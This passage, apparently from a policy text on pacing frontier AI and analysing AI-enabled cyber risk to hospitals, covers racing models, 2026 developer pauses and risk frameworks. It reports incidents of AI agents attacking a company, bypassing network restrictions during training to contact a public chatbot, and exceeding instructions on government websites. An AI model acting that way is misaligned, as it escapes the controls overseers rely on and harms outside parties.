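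*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, extends this reasoning to any number of teams. Each team has a skill level and chooses its precautions, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus precautions finishes first, and only its AI matters. The chance that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's precautions. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

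More competitors tend to make the race more dangerous. When each of n teams knows only its own skill x, it chooses precautions of x / (1 + (n − 1)e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1), a team with a skill of 1 takes half the possible precautions when it has one rival and a fifth when it has four. If enmity is halved, those fractions rise to two-thirds and one-third. Extra teams add the most danger when winning depends more on cutting precautions than on skill. Where skill differs widely, the best team can usually be careful and still win.

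Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that, in their model, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' skill. In one example, two teams have full enmity and their skill may lie anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both take full precautions and no disaster occurs. If each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is about 33%. If each also knows its rival's skill, the chance rises to about 42%, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

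The model assumes a single prize, one decision per team and no government, while real developers release several AI models a year and can change course. It still gives a reason to be careful about what inspectors publish, since reports on precautions support an agreement but reports on who is ahead may speed up the race. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. Governments need such figures to plan, but publishing them also informs rivals.

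### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI's main pauses began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then fairly quickly allowed this again under tighter restrictions. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued.

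Astra was not involved in the attack, but OpenAI had slowed its development on 7 August because of its cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had made such a commitment before. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks later. The added safeguards may slow OpenAI down for longer than the pause did, since OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

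OpenAI paused again on 25 September, five days after an agent in a training run found a gap in the network controls and contacted a public chatbot. It stopped that run permanently and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The pause did not cover work on less capable models. OpenAI set no date for resuming, but first had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further tests. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites.

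On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The earlier GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's flagship.

In mid-August, Anthropic was still arguing that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pause did not cover lower-risk training, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

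Calls for a common slowdown accompanied these pauses. The July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown but did not ask for an immediate pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi describes the debate that followed about when slowing down would be wise and whether to prepare for it at all.

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to gain "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" (quoted in White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). He proposed that developers admit independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. The companies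 have since given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the weights better and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and he acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time, though by no means all of it (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). Anthropic also continued to sell new products. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November,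 but it is holding some newer models back from general release until it can detect misuse better.

Anthropic is also testing a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and to let an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he gave no values for those thresholds and presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not lasting commitments.

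OpenAI's leaders prefer shared limits. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to monitor and understand AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

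Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in their reply to Amodei, published a few hours after his second essay. They want flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and they want developers to show that they have dealt with the risks of one level before moving to the next. Their plan offers a way to measure compliance, but according to UA.News, they didn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan includes inspectors and the power to block a model, but it would need Congress to act.

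The record is good evidence that a developer can stop part of its work within days when it wants to, but poor evidence that such pauses slow the field. While Anthropic was delaying its training run, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The claim that Anthropic delayed the run also rests on the company's own word, although it had already told investors in its stock market prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

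### Obstacles and replies

Competition with China is the most common argument against slowing down. Amodei rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that size. China's foreign ministry dismissed his September proposal as "fearmongering", and White reports that the country has no plans to slow down.

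Amodei replies that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. He would also protect the American lead with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei implies and that the United States has ways to manage the risk of losing it. Both replies depend on keeping China behind. In the racing model, controls may widen the gap in skill, which lets the leader be more careful, but they may also increase enmity, which makes both sides less careful and an agreement harder to reach.

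An agreement could begin with measures that are easier to accept than a limit on the speed of development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the levels of agreement that Amodei proposed. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, was the most feasible, followed by common testing before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers, which is a smaller commitment than any of these.

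Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to discuss how to harness AI for good, Cyprus Mail reports. He has published no terms for an agreement. The G20 has the right members, including the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. A statement on testing or dangerous uses is a realistic hope for 2027, but an enforceable limit on training would require a separate treaty or matching national laws.

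President Trump opposes a general slowdown. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China. But his administration has restrained individual models. *Locked Down*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, describes how officials told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models temporarily, stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access through the Project Glasswing programme, and put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 that took it off the market. The government can therefore restrict a model's release, and who has access to it, without a new law. Leicht warns that it does so secretly and unpredictably, which concentrates power in the executive and the intelligence agencies.

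A binding limit on the pace of AI development would need an act of Congress, where Democrats will take control in January 2027 after winning the midterm elections. Trump could veto a bill, and both chambers would need two-thirds majorities to override him. State law is another route. In its newsletter *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI called for changes to California's AI safety law, SB 53, that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training as well as after it.

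Antitrust law makes voluntary agreements risky. American law forbids competitors to agree among themselves to restrict output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Good intentions are a weak defence. An engineers' association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court still struck down its ban on competitive bidding in 1978. A developer can still pause on its own, and companies may lobby together for a law that binds them all. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of what OpenAI does alone, but companies would be wise to seek an exemption or a statute before agreeing to Pachocki's common limits.

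Commercial motives can discourage delay or favour it. A delay costs revenue, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. But a reputation for caution can also be worth money. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delay, and its shares closed 15.9% higher that day. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so investors may not have been rewarding restraint. OpenAI put off its own flotation beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. The same newsletter that discussed OpenAI's pause also announced that the company was joining a data-centre project in Ohio of about eight gigawatts, so OpenAI clearly did not expect to need less computing power.

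Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes rules in its own favour. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the charge in October 2025. Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology. The charge is weakened by the fact that Amodei's proposals would bind only frontier developers, sparing smaller rivals the cost. But according to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam argues that incumbents with large legal teams could write such rules to keep newcomers out of the frontier. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce the rules.

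An analyst cannot determine whether Amodei is sincere, but she can assess a proposed rule without knowing. She can ask whether it would burden its sponsor, whether an outsider could check compliance, and whether a newcomer could meet the requirements. Some critics think the proposals are too weak regardless of his sincerity. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

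### Whether technology can be held back

The history of genetic engineering shows that a technology can sometimes be held back, though opponents of restraint often argue otherwise. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria might spread disease. As far as historians know, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk, including weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976.

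Several conditions made this pause easier to keep than a pause in AI would be:

- Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew each other. AI has few frontier developers too, but they are commercial rivals and some are in rival countries.
- Public funders could withdraw grants from anyone who disobeyed. Private investors pay for most frontier AI.
- Hardly any company had money at stake yet. In AI, hundreds of billions of dollars depend on continued progress.
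- Berg and his colleagues asked for a delay to certain experiments and left other biology alone. The pauses of 2026 were similarly narrow, so AI can meet this condition.
- Scientists could see how the pause would end, because they could design containment within months. AI developers have no agreed test that would show when it is safe to continue.
- A biologist gained little from a secret experiment, since credit came from publishing it. An AI company can profit from a model that it uses only internally.

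AI is easier to restrain than genetic engineering in one respect. A large training run needs huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which governments can trace and control, while a biologist in the 1970s needed only an ordinary laboratory. This helps restrain frontier development, but it does much less against someone who downloads a finished model and runs it on rented computers.

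Arms control shows how much verification matters. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from far away. France and China did not join and carried out such tests for years afterwards. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Export controls on software can also fail. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption, but the code spread anyway, and by 2000 officials had dropped most of the restrictions. Leicht treats this as a rare case in which a modern state failed to restrict a technology, because the technology was so hard to contain.

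These cases suggest that restraint has a fair chance of working when there are only a few actors and they need scarce, visible inputs, as with nuclear testing. Frontier training is closer to this situation. Restraint has a poor chance when anyone can copy the result, as with encryption, and open-weight models are closer to that. The cases are too few for a statistical test, and they leave out technologies abandoned so early that nobody remembers them.

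### Estimating the months gained

A government can turn all this into a rough estimate by asking five questions about any proposed restraint.

1. Does the measure still act on something that has not happened? If the weights are already public, it gains nothing.
2. How long is the delay, after subtracting what continuing work will recover? A delay of D months, of which the developer recovers a fraction c, is a net delay of D × (1 − c).
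3. How far behind is the best developer whom the measure does not bind? The gain cannot exceed this gap, G.
4. Can the measure start before the capability spreads?
5. How likely is it to hold, given who can check it and what a breach would cost?

If the answers to questions 1 and 4 are yes, the months gained are the smaller of D × (1 − c) and G. Suppose Anthropic's delay (D) is six weeks, or 1.5 months, and continuing research recovers a third of it (c). The net delay is then one month. If a rival would reach the same capability half a month after Anthropic (G), society gains half a month. If the rival would have reached it before Anthropic, society gains nothing.

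The analyst applies the questions to three measures that could affect attacks on hospitals. All the figures are invented.

| | Net delay (months) | Gap to next developer (months) | Gain if it holds (months) | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer delays its next model | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 90% |
| Closed developers limit cyber functions and block copying of their models' output | 1 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
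| The leading open-weight developer withholds its next weights | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10% |

The delay to the next frontier model doesn't hold back the capability that worries the ministers, because a closed model already has it. It might hold back some later, more dangerous capability by half a month. Limits on closed models work indirectly, by making it harder for others to train on those models' output. If the leading open-weight developer withholds its weights for six months, another developer publishes an equally capable model after two months.

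The analyst should report each gain and its chance separately, rather than multiply them and add up the results. The ministers have a deadline, and a 10% chance of two extra months is not worth the same to them as a certain fifth of a month. She should then check whether each gain would change any decision.

An extra month would leave 3 to 6 months before the capability spreads, instead of 2 to 5. Guidance to hospitals takes three months, so in the worst case it would arrive just as the capability spreads rather than a month too late. Two extra months would leave 4 to 7, and guidance would be in time across the whole range, but the agency rule would still be at least eight months late. A G20 agreement could change that only if it bound the developers of open-weight models and took effect within months. Burnham has not yet proposed any terms.

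She therefore advises ministers to ask developers for limits on cyber functions and early access for hospital defenders, since both requests take few resources and could begin at once. Her timetable does not rely on either. The rule will come after attackers have the capability, so it has to reduce the harm from attacks that nobody has prevented.

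## Breaking a risk into parts and finding where to intervene

A rule that comes late can reduce harm only if it acts at the right point between the attacker and the damaged service. An analyst can look for that point by dividing the risk into parts, estimating how much each contributes, and asking which ones the government can change.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

National security analysts commonly divide a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence (TVC). The threat is who or what may cause harm, the vulnerability is what is exposed, and the consequence is how bad the result would be. Analysts often multiply the three:

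Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Converging Risks* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists think tank, applies this formula to AI and treats the threat as intent multiplied by capability. A gang that wants to extort money from hospitals but cannot break into their computers has the intent without the capability, so it poses little threat. AI can supply the capability while the intent stays the same.

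Dividing a risk into parts is useful because a government can often reduce one part when it has little power over another. Vaccination against polio left far fewer people susceptible to the virus and slowed its transmission, so the risk fell sharply although the virus still exists. During the Cold War, hotlines made the superpowers less likely to misread each other, and later treaties reduced the possible damage by limiting arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists counts both as real reductions in risk, even though the weapons remained. Similarly, an analyst who expects criminals to get a capability whatever her government does can look for other parts of the risk to reduce.

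AI can increase all three parts at once. A short guide from the same project, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, uses cyberattacks as an example. The threat grows because AI tools reduce the time, money and expertise an attack requires. Vulnerability grows because AI helps attackers exploit complex digital systems and deceive many employees with individually tailored messages. The consequences grow when a limited incident spreads through connected systems and disrupts services the attacker may not have targeted. AI can also reduce each part, for instance when defenders use it to find and repair flaws.

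The parts can be hard to separate. If an organisation supervises a powerful AI system badly, the poor supervision is a vulnerability, but the system it fails to control may itself become a threat. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether any given proposal treats people, people working with AI, or AI systems themselves as the actor. Another of its five recommended questions is whether evidence will arrive in time to change course.

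*Converging Risks* is based on six roundtables and a series of briefings and consultations in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for this work. More than 300 people from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations attended the workshops. The roundtables covered nuclear weapons, biology, cyberattacks, military uses, highly autonomous AI and the links among these subjects. This range of participants makes it less likely that the report overlooked a major concern in those fields. The organisers did not seek consensus, however, so neither attending nor being listed as a contributor implies support for the report's conclusions or recommendations. Participants also cannot measure how large each part of a risk is by discussing it at a roundtable.

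The Federation of American Scientists intends its recommendations, a foundation and five "pillars", to be useful under more than one view of where AI is heading. The table shows which parts of the risk each one mainly affects. The hospital measures are illustrations.

| Recommendation | Parts mainly affected | Possible measure for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Government capacity (the foundation) | All three | A technical team that can check developers' claims |
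| Testing and early warning | Uncertainty about all three | Regular tests of what open-weight models can do |
| Controls on models, their weights and access to them | Threat, vulnerability | Limits on who can use a model's cyber functions |
| Rules for how institutions use AI | Vulnerability, consequence | A tested way to keep working when an AI tool fails |
| Advantage for defenders | Threat, vulnerability | Early access to the best models for hospital security staff |
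| Resilience | Consequence | Backups, and drills for working without computers |

The report matches its recommendations to the parts of the risk only loosely. According to its summary, every recommendation has some effect on every part, so a minister with a limited budget cannot tell from it what to fund first. To set priorities, an analyst needs at least rough numbers. The report does usefully warn that resilience should not become an excuse for tolerating preventable dangers.

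### Working out which part drives the risk

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals without much help from AI make three serious attempts every ten years to disable a hospital in one region. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and a successful attack does $50 million of damage. AI then raises these figures to nine attempts every ten years, a 30% chance of success and $60 million of damage.

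Before: 0.3 × 0.2 × $50 million = $3 million a year

After: 0.9 × 0.3 × $60 million = $16.2 million a year

These losses are averages. In most years no attack succeeds, but a successful one costs many times the average. The region could expect a successful attack about every 17 years before AI and about every four years after it. Ministers may find those intervals easier to understand than an average loss, and a hospital that must survive a year with an attack also needs to know the $60 million figure.

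The expected loss is 5.4 times as high as before. To find out why, the analyst can change one part at a time and leave the other two at their old values.

| Part | Before | After | Increase | Annual loss if only this part changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat (attempts a year) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 times | $9 million |
| Vulnerability (chance of success) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 times | $4.5 million |
| Consequence (damage per success) | $50 million | $60 million | 1.2 times | $3.6 million |

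The threat contributes most to the rise. On its own it would add $6 million a year, compared with $1.5 million for vulnerability and $0.6 million for consequence. These separate increases add up to $8.1 million, but the total rises by $13.2 million because the extra attacks are also more likely to succeed and do more damage when they do.

Halving any one of the three parts would halve the loss to $8.1 million, whichever part caused the increase. The government should therefore compare how much each reduction would cost and how long it would take, rather than assume it should concentrate on the threat. It has little power over how many criminals download an open-weight model, but it can do a lot to ensure that hospitals have working backups.

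Multiplying estimates also compounds their errors. If each of the three figures might be half or twice the true value, the true loss could be anywhere from about $2 million to about $130 million a year. The comparison between measures is more reliable than the total, as long as the same errors affect every measure.

### Why multiplying the parts can mislead

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) criticised the use of this formula to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure from terrorists. He argued that it can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most, partly because multiplying averages leaves out correlations between the parts. For example, attackers prefer weak targets, so how often they attack a hospital depends on how vulnerable it is.

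The 0.3 chance of success in the hospital example could conceal exactly this problem. Suppose half the hospitals have a 0.1 chance of being breached when attacked and the other half have a 0.5 chance. The average is 0.3, but that is the right figure only if attackers divide their attempts equally between the two halves. If a share s of the attempts goes to the weak half, the average chance of success per attempt is:

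0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s = 0.1 + 0.4s

This gives 0.3 when half the attempts go to the weak hospitals and 0.5 when all of them do. In the second case, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × $60 million = $27 million a year, so the original estimate of $16.2 million would be 40% too low.

The error can also put regions in the wrong order. Suppose every hospital in a second region has a 0.35 chance of being breached, with the same number of attempts and the same damage as in the first. The second region looks worse on average (0.35 against 0.3), so it would get the money. But if attackers seek out weak hospitals, the first region is worse (0.5 against 0.35). This example disproves the claim that the formula always ranks risks correctly, though we can't tell from it how often the ranking is wrong in practice.

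Defenders can fix this by predicting how attackers will respond before choosing a defence. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox describing two-level models, in which the defender first works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the best result after that response. In the table below, attackers always target the hospitals they are most likely to breach. As before, there are 0.9 attempts a year, and each success does $60 million of damage.

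| Government's choice | Chance of breach, strong half | Chance of breach, weak half | Annual loss using the average | Annual loss if attackers choose the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.5 | $16.2 million | $27 million |
| Improve the strong half | 0.02 | 0.5 | $14 million | $27 million |
| Bring the weak half up to the strong half | 0.1 | 0.1 | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |
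| Improve the weak half further still | 0.1 | 0.02 | $3.2 million | $5.4 million |

Improving the strong hospitals saves nothing, because nobody was going to attack them, though a calculation based on the average would put the savings at over $2 million a year. Once the weak hospitals are as secure as the others, improving them further saves nothing either, because attackers move to the others. The government should therefore first bring the weakest hospitals up to the common level, then raise that level for everyone.

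A full model of this kind needs information about what attackers want and know, which an analyst with ten days won't have. But she can still ask what the attackers would do in response to each measure she considers. They might turn to another hospital or another public service, or they might give up because too few attempts succeed, in which case the threat falls as well. They may also react to the analysis itself, since a published ranking of the least secure hospitals would help them choose targets.

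Attackers do not always pick the weakest target. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread automatically between connected systems and disrupted organisations far beyond its original target. In such an attack, the average vulnerability of everyone connected may be a better guide to the loss than the vulnerability of the weakest. If the analyst does not know which kind of attack to expect, she can calculate the loss both ways and report a range of $16.2 million to $27 million.

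Losses at different hospitals can't always be added up, either. If one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can take patients to its neighbour. If both lose them on the same day, the damage may be far more than twice $60 million. The Federation of American Scientists accepts objections of this sort and calls TVC "a heuristic, and not a literal equation". It is sensible to use TVC this way, as a checklist of a risk's parts and for rough comparisons that the analyst then tests against the attackers' likely response.

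### From a new capability to its effects

Arranging the parts of a risk in causal order makes it easier to think of interventions. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) trace an AI capability through five stages, from its development to its final impact on society, and identify a type of intervention that can act just before each stage. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people.

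| Stage | What happens in the example | What could prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose model that can write such messages | *Development intervention:* train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to criminals | *Diffusion intervention:* release it in steps, or cut off customers who misuse it |
| Use | A criminal uses it to send messages to a company's staff | *Avoidance:* make staff names and contact details harder to find |
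| Initial harm | A message works, and the criminal gets into the company's systems | *Defence:* train staff, flag suspicious messages, require a colleague's approval for access to sensitive files |
| Impact | The company makes weapons, and the criminal sells its secrets to a hostile state | *Remedy:* keep some false documents on the servers, so that the buyer cannot trust what it gets |

The first two types of intervention change what AI can do or who can obtain it. The other three are forms of adaptation, which reduces the harm from a capability while taking its existence and spread as given. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to use both approaches, but they expect the first two types to become less effective as capabilities spread. Blocking a capability also blocks its good uses. For example, removing a model's knowledge of viruses to keep it from helping bioterrorists would also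 keep it from helping medical students learn about them.

Although courts impose punishment after the crime, it belongs under avoidance because it works by discouraging people who have not yet acted. A government can also discourage them by making success unlikely. Military strategists call these two methods deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Denial may be more promising against criminals who work from countries that won't extradite them.

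The same events can fit the five stages in more than one way, so Bernardi and colleagues recommend fixing one use, harm or impact first and arranging the other stages around it. The analyst takes the disabling of a hospital's computers as the initial harm. Phishing is then one of several uses of AI that could lead to it, and the impact includes cancelled operations, delayed emergency treatment and the cost of repairs. If she had chosen the theft of patient records instead, she would have found different remedies, because restoring records, which helps when they are lost, does not make stolen ones secret again.

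Attacks on critical infrastructure are one of the paper's three worked cases. For avoidance, it suggests international agreements on prosecuting attackers and better detection of intruders. AI that finds and repairs flaws and networks for sharing information about attacks would strengthen defence. The remedies include backup power for hospitals, drills for restoring damaged systems, and compensation. The paper presents these ideas without ranking their effectiveness, so the analyst has to compare them.

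Her earlier figures fit the last three stages. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces their chance of success, and remedy reduces the damage. She starts from the estimate of $16.2 million a year and uses an invented effect for one measure of each type.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Annual loss | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance: more prosecutions | 0.9 attempts fall to 0.8 | $14.4 million | $1.8 million |
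| Defence: faster repair of known flaws | 0.3 chance falls to 0.2 | $10.8 million | $5.4 million |
| Remedy: tested backups and practice in working on paper | $60 million falls to $30 million | $8.1 million | $8.1 million |
| All three together | All of the above | $4.8 million | $11.4 million |

The savings from the three measures taken separately add up to $15.3 million, but together they save only $11.4 million, because each can act only on the harm that the others leave. If three departments each claimed the full saving from their own measure, the government would overstate the total by $3.9 million.

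On these figures, backups and practice working on paper are the best investment if the three measures cost about the same. Guidance recommending them can also be issued within months, while prosecutions depend on foreign police forces. Compensation would not appear in the table because it leaves the total loss unchanged. It moves the loss from a hospital or patient to taxpayers or an insurer, which may matter a great deal to whoever would otherwise have to pay.

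Relying on the best measure alone would still be risky. The Federation of American Scientists recommends layers of protection and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that a disaster gets through only when the holes line up. Multiplying the effects of three measures assumes that they fail independently, but Cox's problem can also arise between vulnerability and consequence. In a poorly funded hospital, the same overworked technician may both repair flaws and test backups. Successful attacks would then tend to hit hospitals that cannot recover, and the true loss would be higher than $4.8 million.

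### Measuring how prepared a society is

The effect of these measures depends on the society that adopts them. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring the results. They call a society resilient if it has the capacity to keep this cycle going. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess that capacity for a whole country, to complement tests of AI models with information about the places where people will use or misuse the models.

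Their framework sorts indicators into three groups:

- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that expose a country to harm. For cyberattacks, these include how heavily it relies on digital services and how many serious attacks it already suffers.
- **Coping capacity** is the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Indicators include the number of cybersecurity professionals, arrangements for responding to incidents, and how quickly organisations install software fixes.
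- **Adaptive capacity** consists of policies that reduce the risk over a longer period, such as training future specialists and setting security standards for critical infrastructure.

"Vulnerability" has a different meaning here than in the hospital calculation, where it was the chance that an attempt succeeds. Installing fixes quickly counts as coping capacity in this framework but would lower vulnerability in TVC. An analyst who carries a score from one framework into the other may count the same strength twice.

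Many indicators are rough substitutes for what the analyst wants to know. Gandhi and colleagues suggest, for example, that the number of people in a country who use GitHub, a website for sharing code, could indicate how many cybersecurity professionals are available. The figure is easy to get, but most programmers are not security specialists, and a country may have plenty of specialists without any of them working for a hospital.

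The framework has been tried on one country, Australia, using public data. The trial found several weaknesses there, including a shortage of cybersecurity staff and government bodies that did not follow good security practice. It produced no overall score, and it was hard to judge whether Australia was prepared enough because nobody has defined adequate preparation for AI. Many of the sources were international rankings, which can place one country ahead of another without showing that either is safe. The trial also found no cybersecurity index with sufficiently detailed data.

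The trial covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues propose extending the framework to loss of control over AI, excessive dependence on it and AI failures in financial markets, but have not yet applied it to these risks. They also did not compare countries or check whether those with better indicators suffered less damage in real attacks, so the framework is a reasonable list of things to examine but can't yet be used to predict losses.

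They suggest that developers could use the results when deciding on safeguards, giving a model's cyber abilities less weight where a country is well protected. This might work for a service that a company offers only in that country, but it wouldn't work for an open-weight model, which criminals anywhere can use against hospitals in any country.

The framework can also describe a single sector, so the analyst applies its three headings to hospitals. She asks which services stop when the network fails, how long the last full restoration from backups took, and whether the hospital has the money and staff to improve next year. She asks for the weakest hospitals' answers as well as the average, because attackers look for weak hospitals and a national average would hide them.

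### Choosing a framework for the task

TVC is best suited to hostile acts. It separates what attackers can do from the weaknesses they exploit, which prompts analysts to ask how attackers would respond to a defence. The chain of causes is better for choosing measures, because it leads analysts to consider what people can do before and after an attack. The capacity assessment helps to decide which places need those measures most. All three methods start with a risk that someone has already identified.

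Long catalogues of risks help analysts catch risks they have missed. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database with well over a thousand entries from published lists of AI risks. It sorts them by subject and by cause, including whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues published a smaller taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI, with 13 categories of harm to society and 50 sources of harm. Its categories include damage to democracy, concentration of power and irreversible change.

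An analyst can go through the headings of either catalogue in an hour or two and write a short reason beside each one she leaves out. In the hospital case, the distinction between intentional and unintentional harm would remind her that a hospital's own AI software might fail without an attack. A heading on misinformation might prompt her to consider false reports that an emergency department has closed, which could do harm even while its computers are working.

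A catalogue of risks is a poor guide to priorities. Ten entries on one subject may mean only that ten papers discussed it, and a new danger has no entry until somebody publishes work on it. Gandhi and colleagues relay another criticism, that exhaustive lists make social effects look independent and comparable when they are neither. Such lists also give whoever compiles them a say in which harms count. It therefore makes sense to consult a catalogue at the start, to choose the scope, and again near the end, to look for gaps.

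None of these methods accounts for the benefits of AI, which is a serious omission when a measure would take away something useful. Limits on the cyber functions of AI models may hinder criminals, but they may also hinder the only security technician at a small hospital, who uses the same functions to find flaws. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, offers a framework for such cases, to be read alongside a risk assessment. He argues that the EU's AI Act, despite its detailed treatment of risk, has no mechanism for weighing benefits to society.

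Fourie defines those benefits in terms of freedom. He considers whether an AI system strengthens people's own capabilities, such as their health and education, and whether it widens the opportunities around them, such as decent work and fair institutions. He takes the topics from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals because most countries have already accepted them. The process then has three stages, which he calls spaces:

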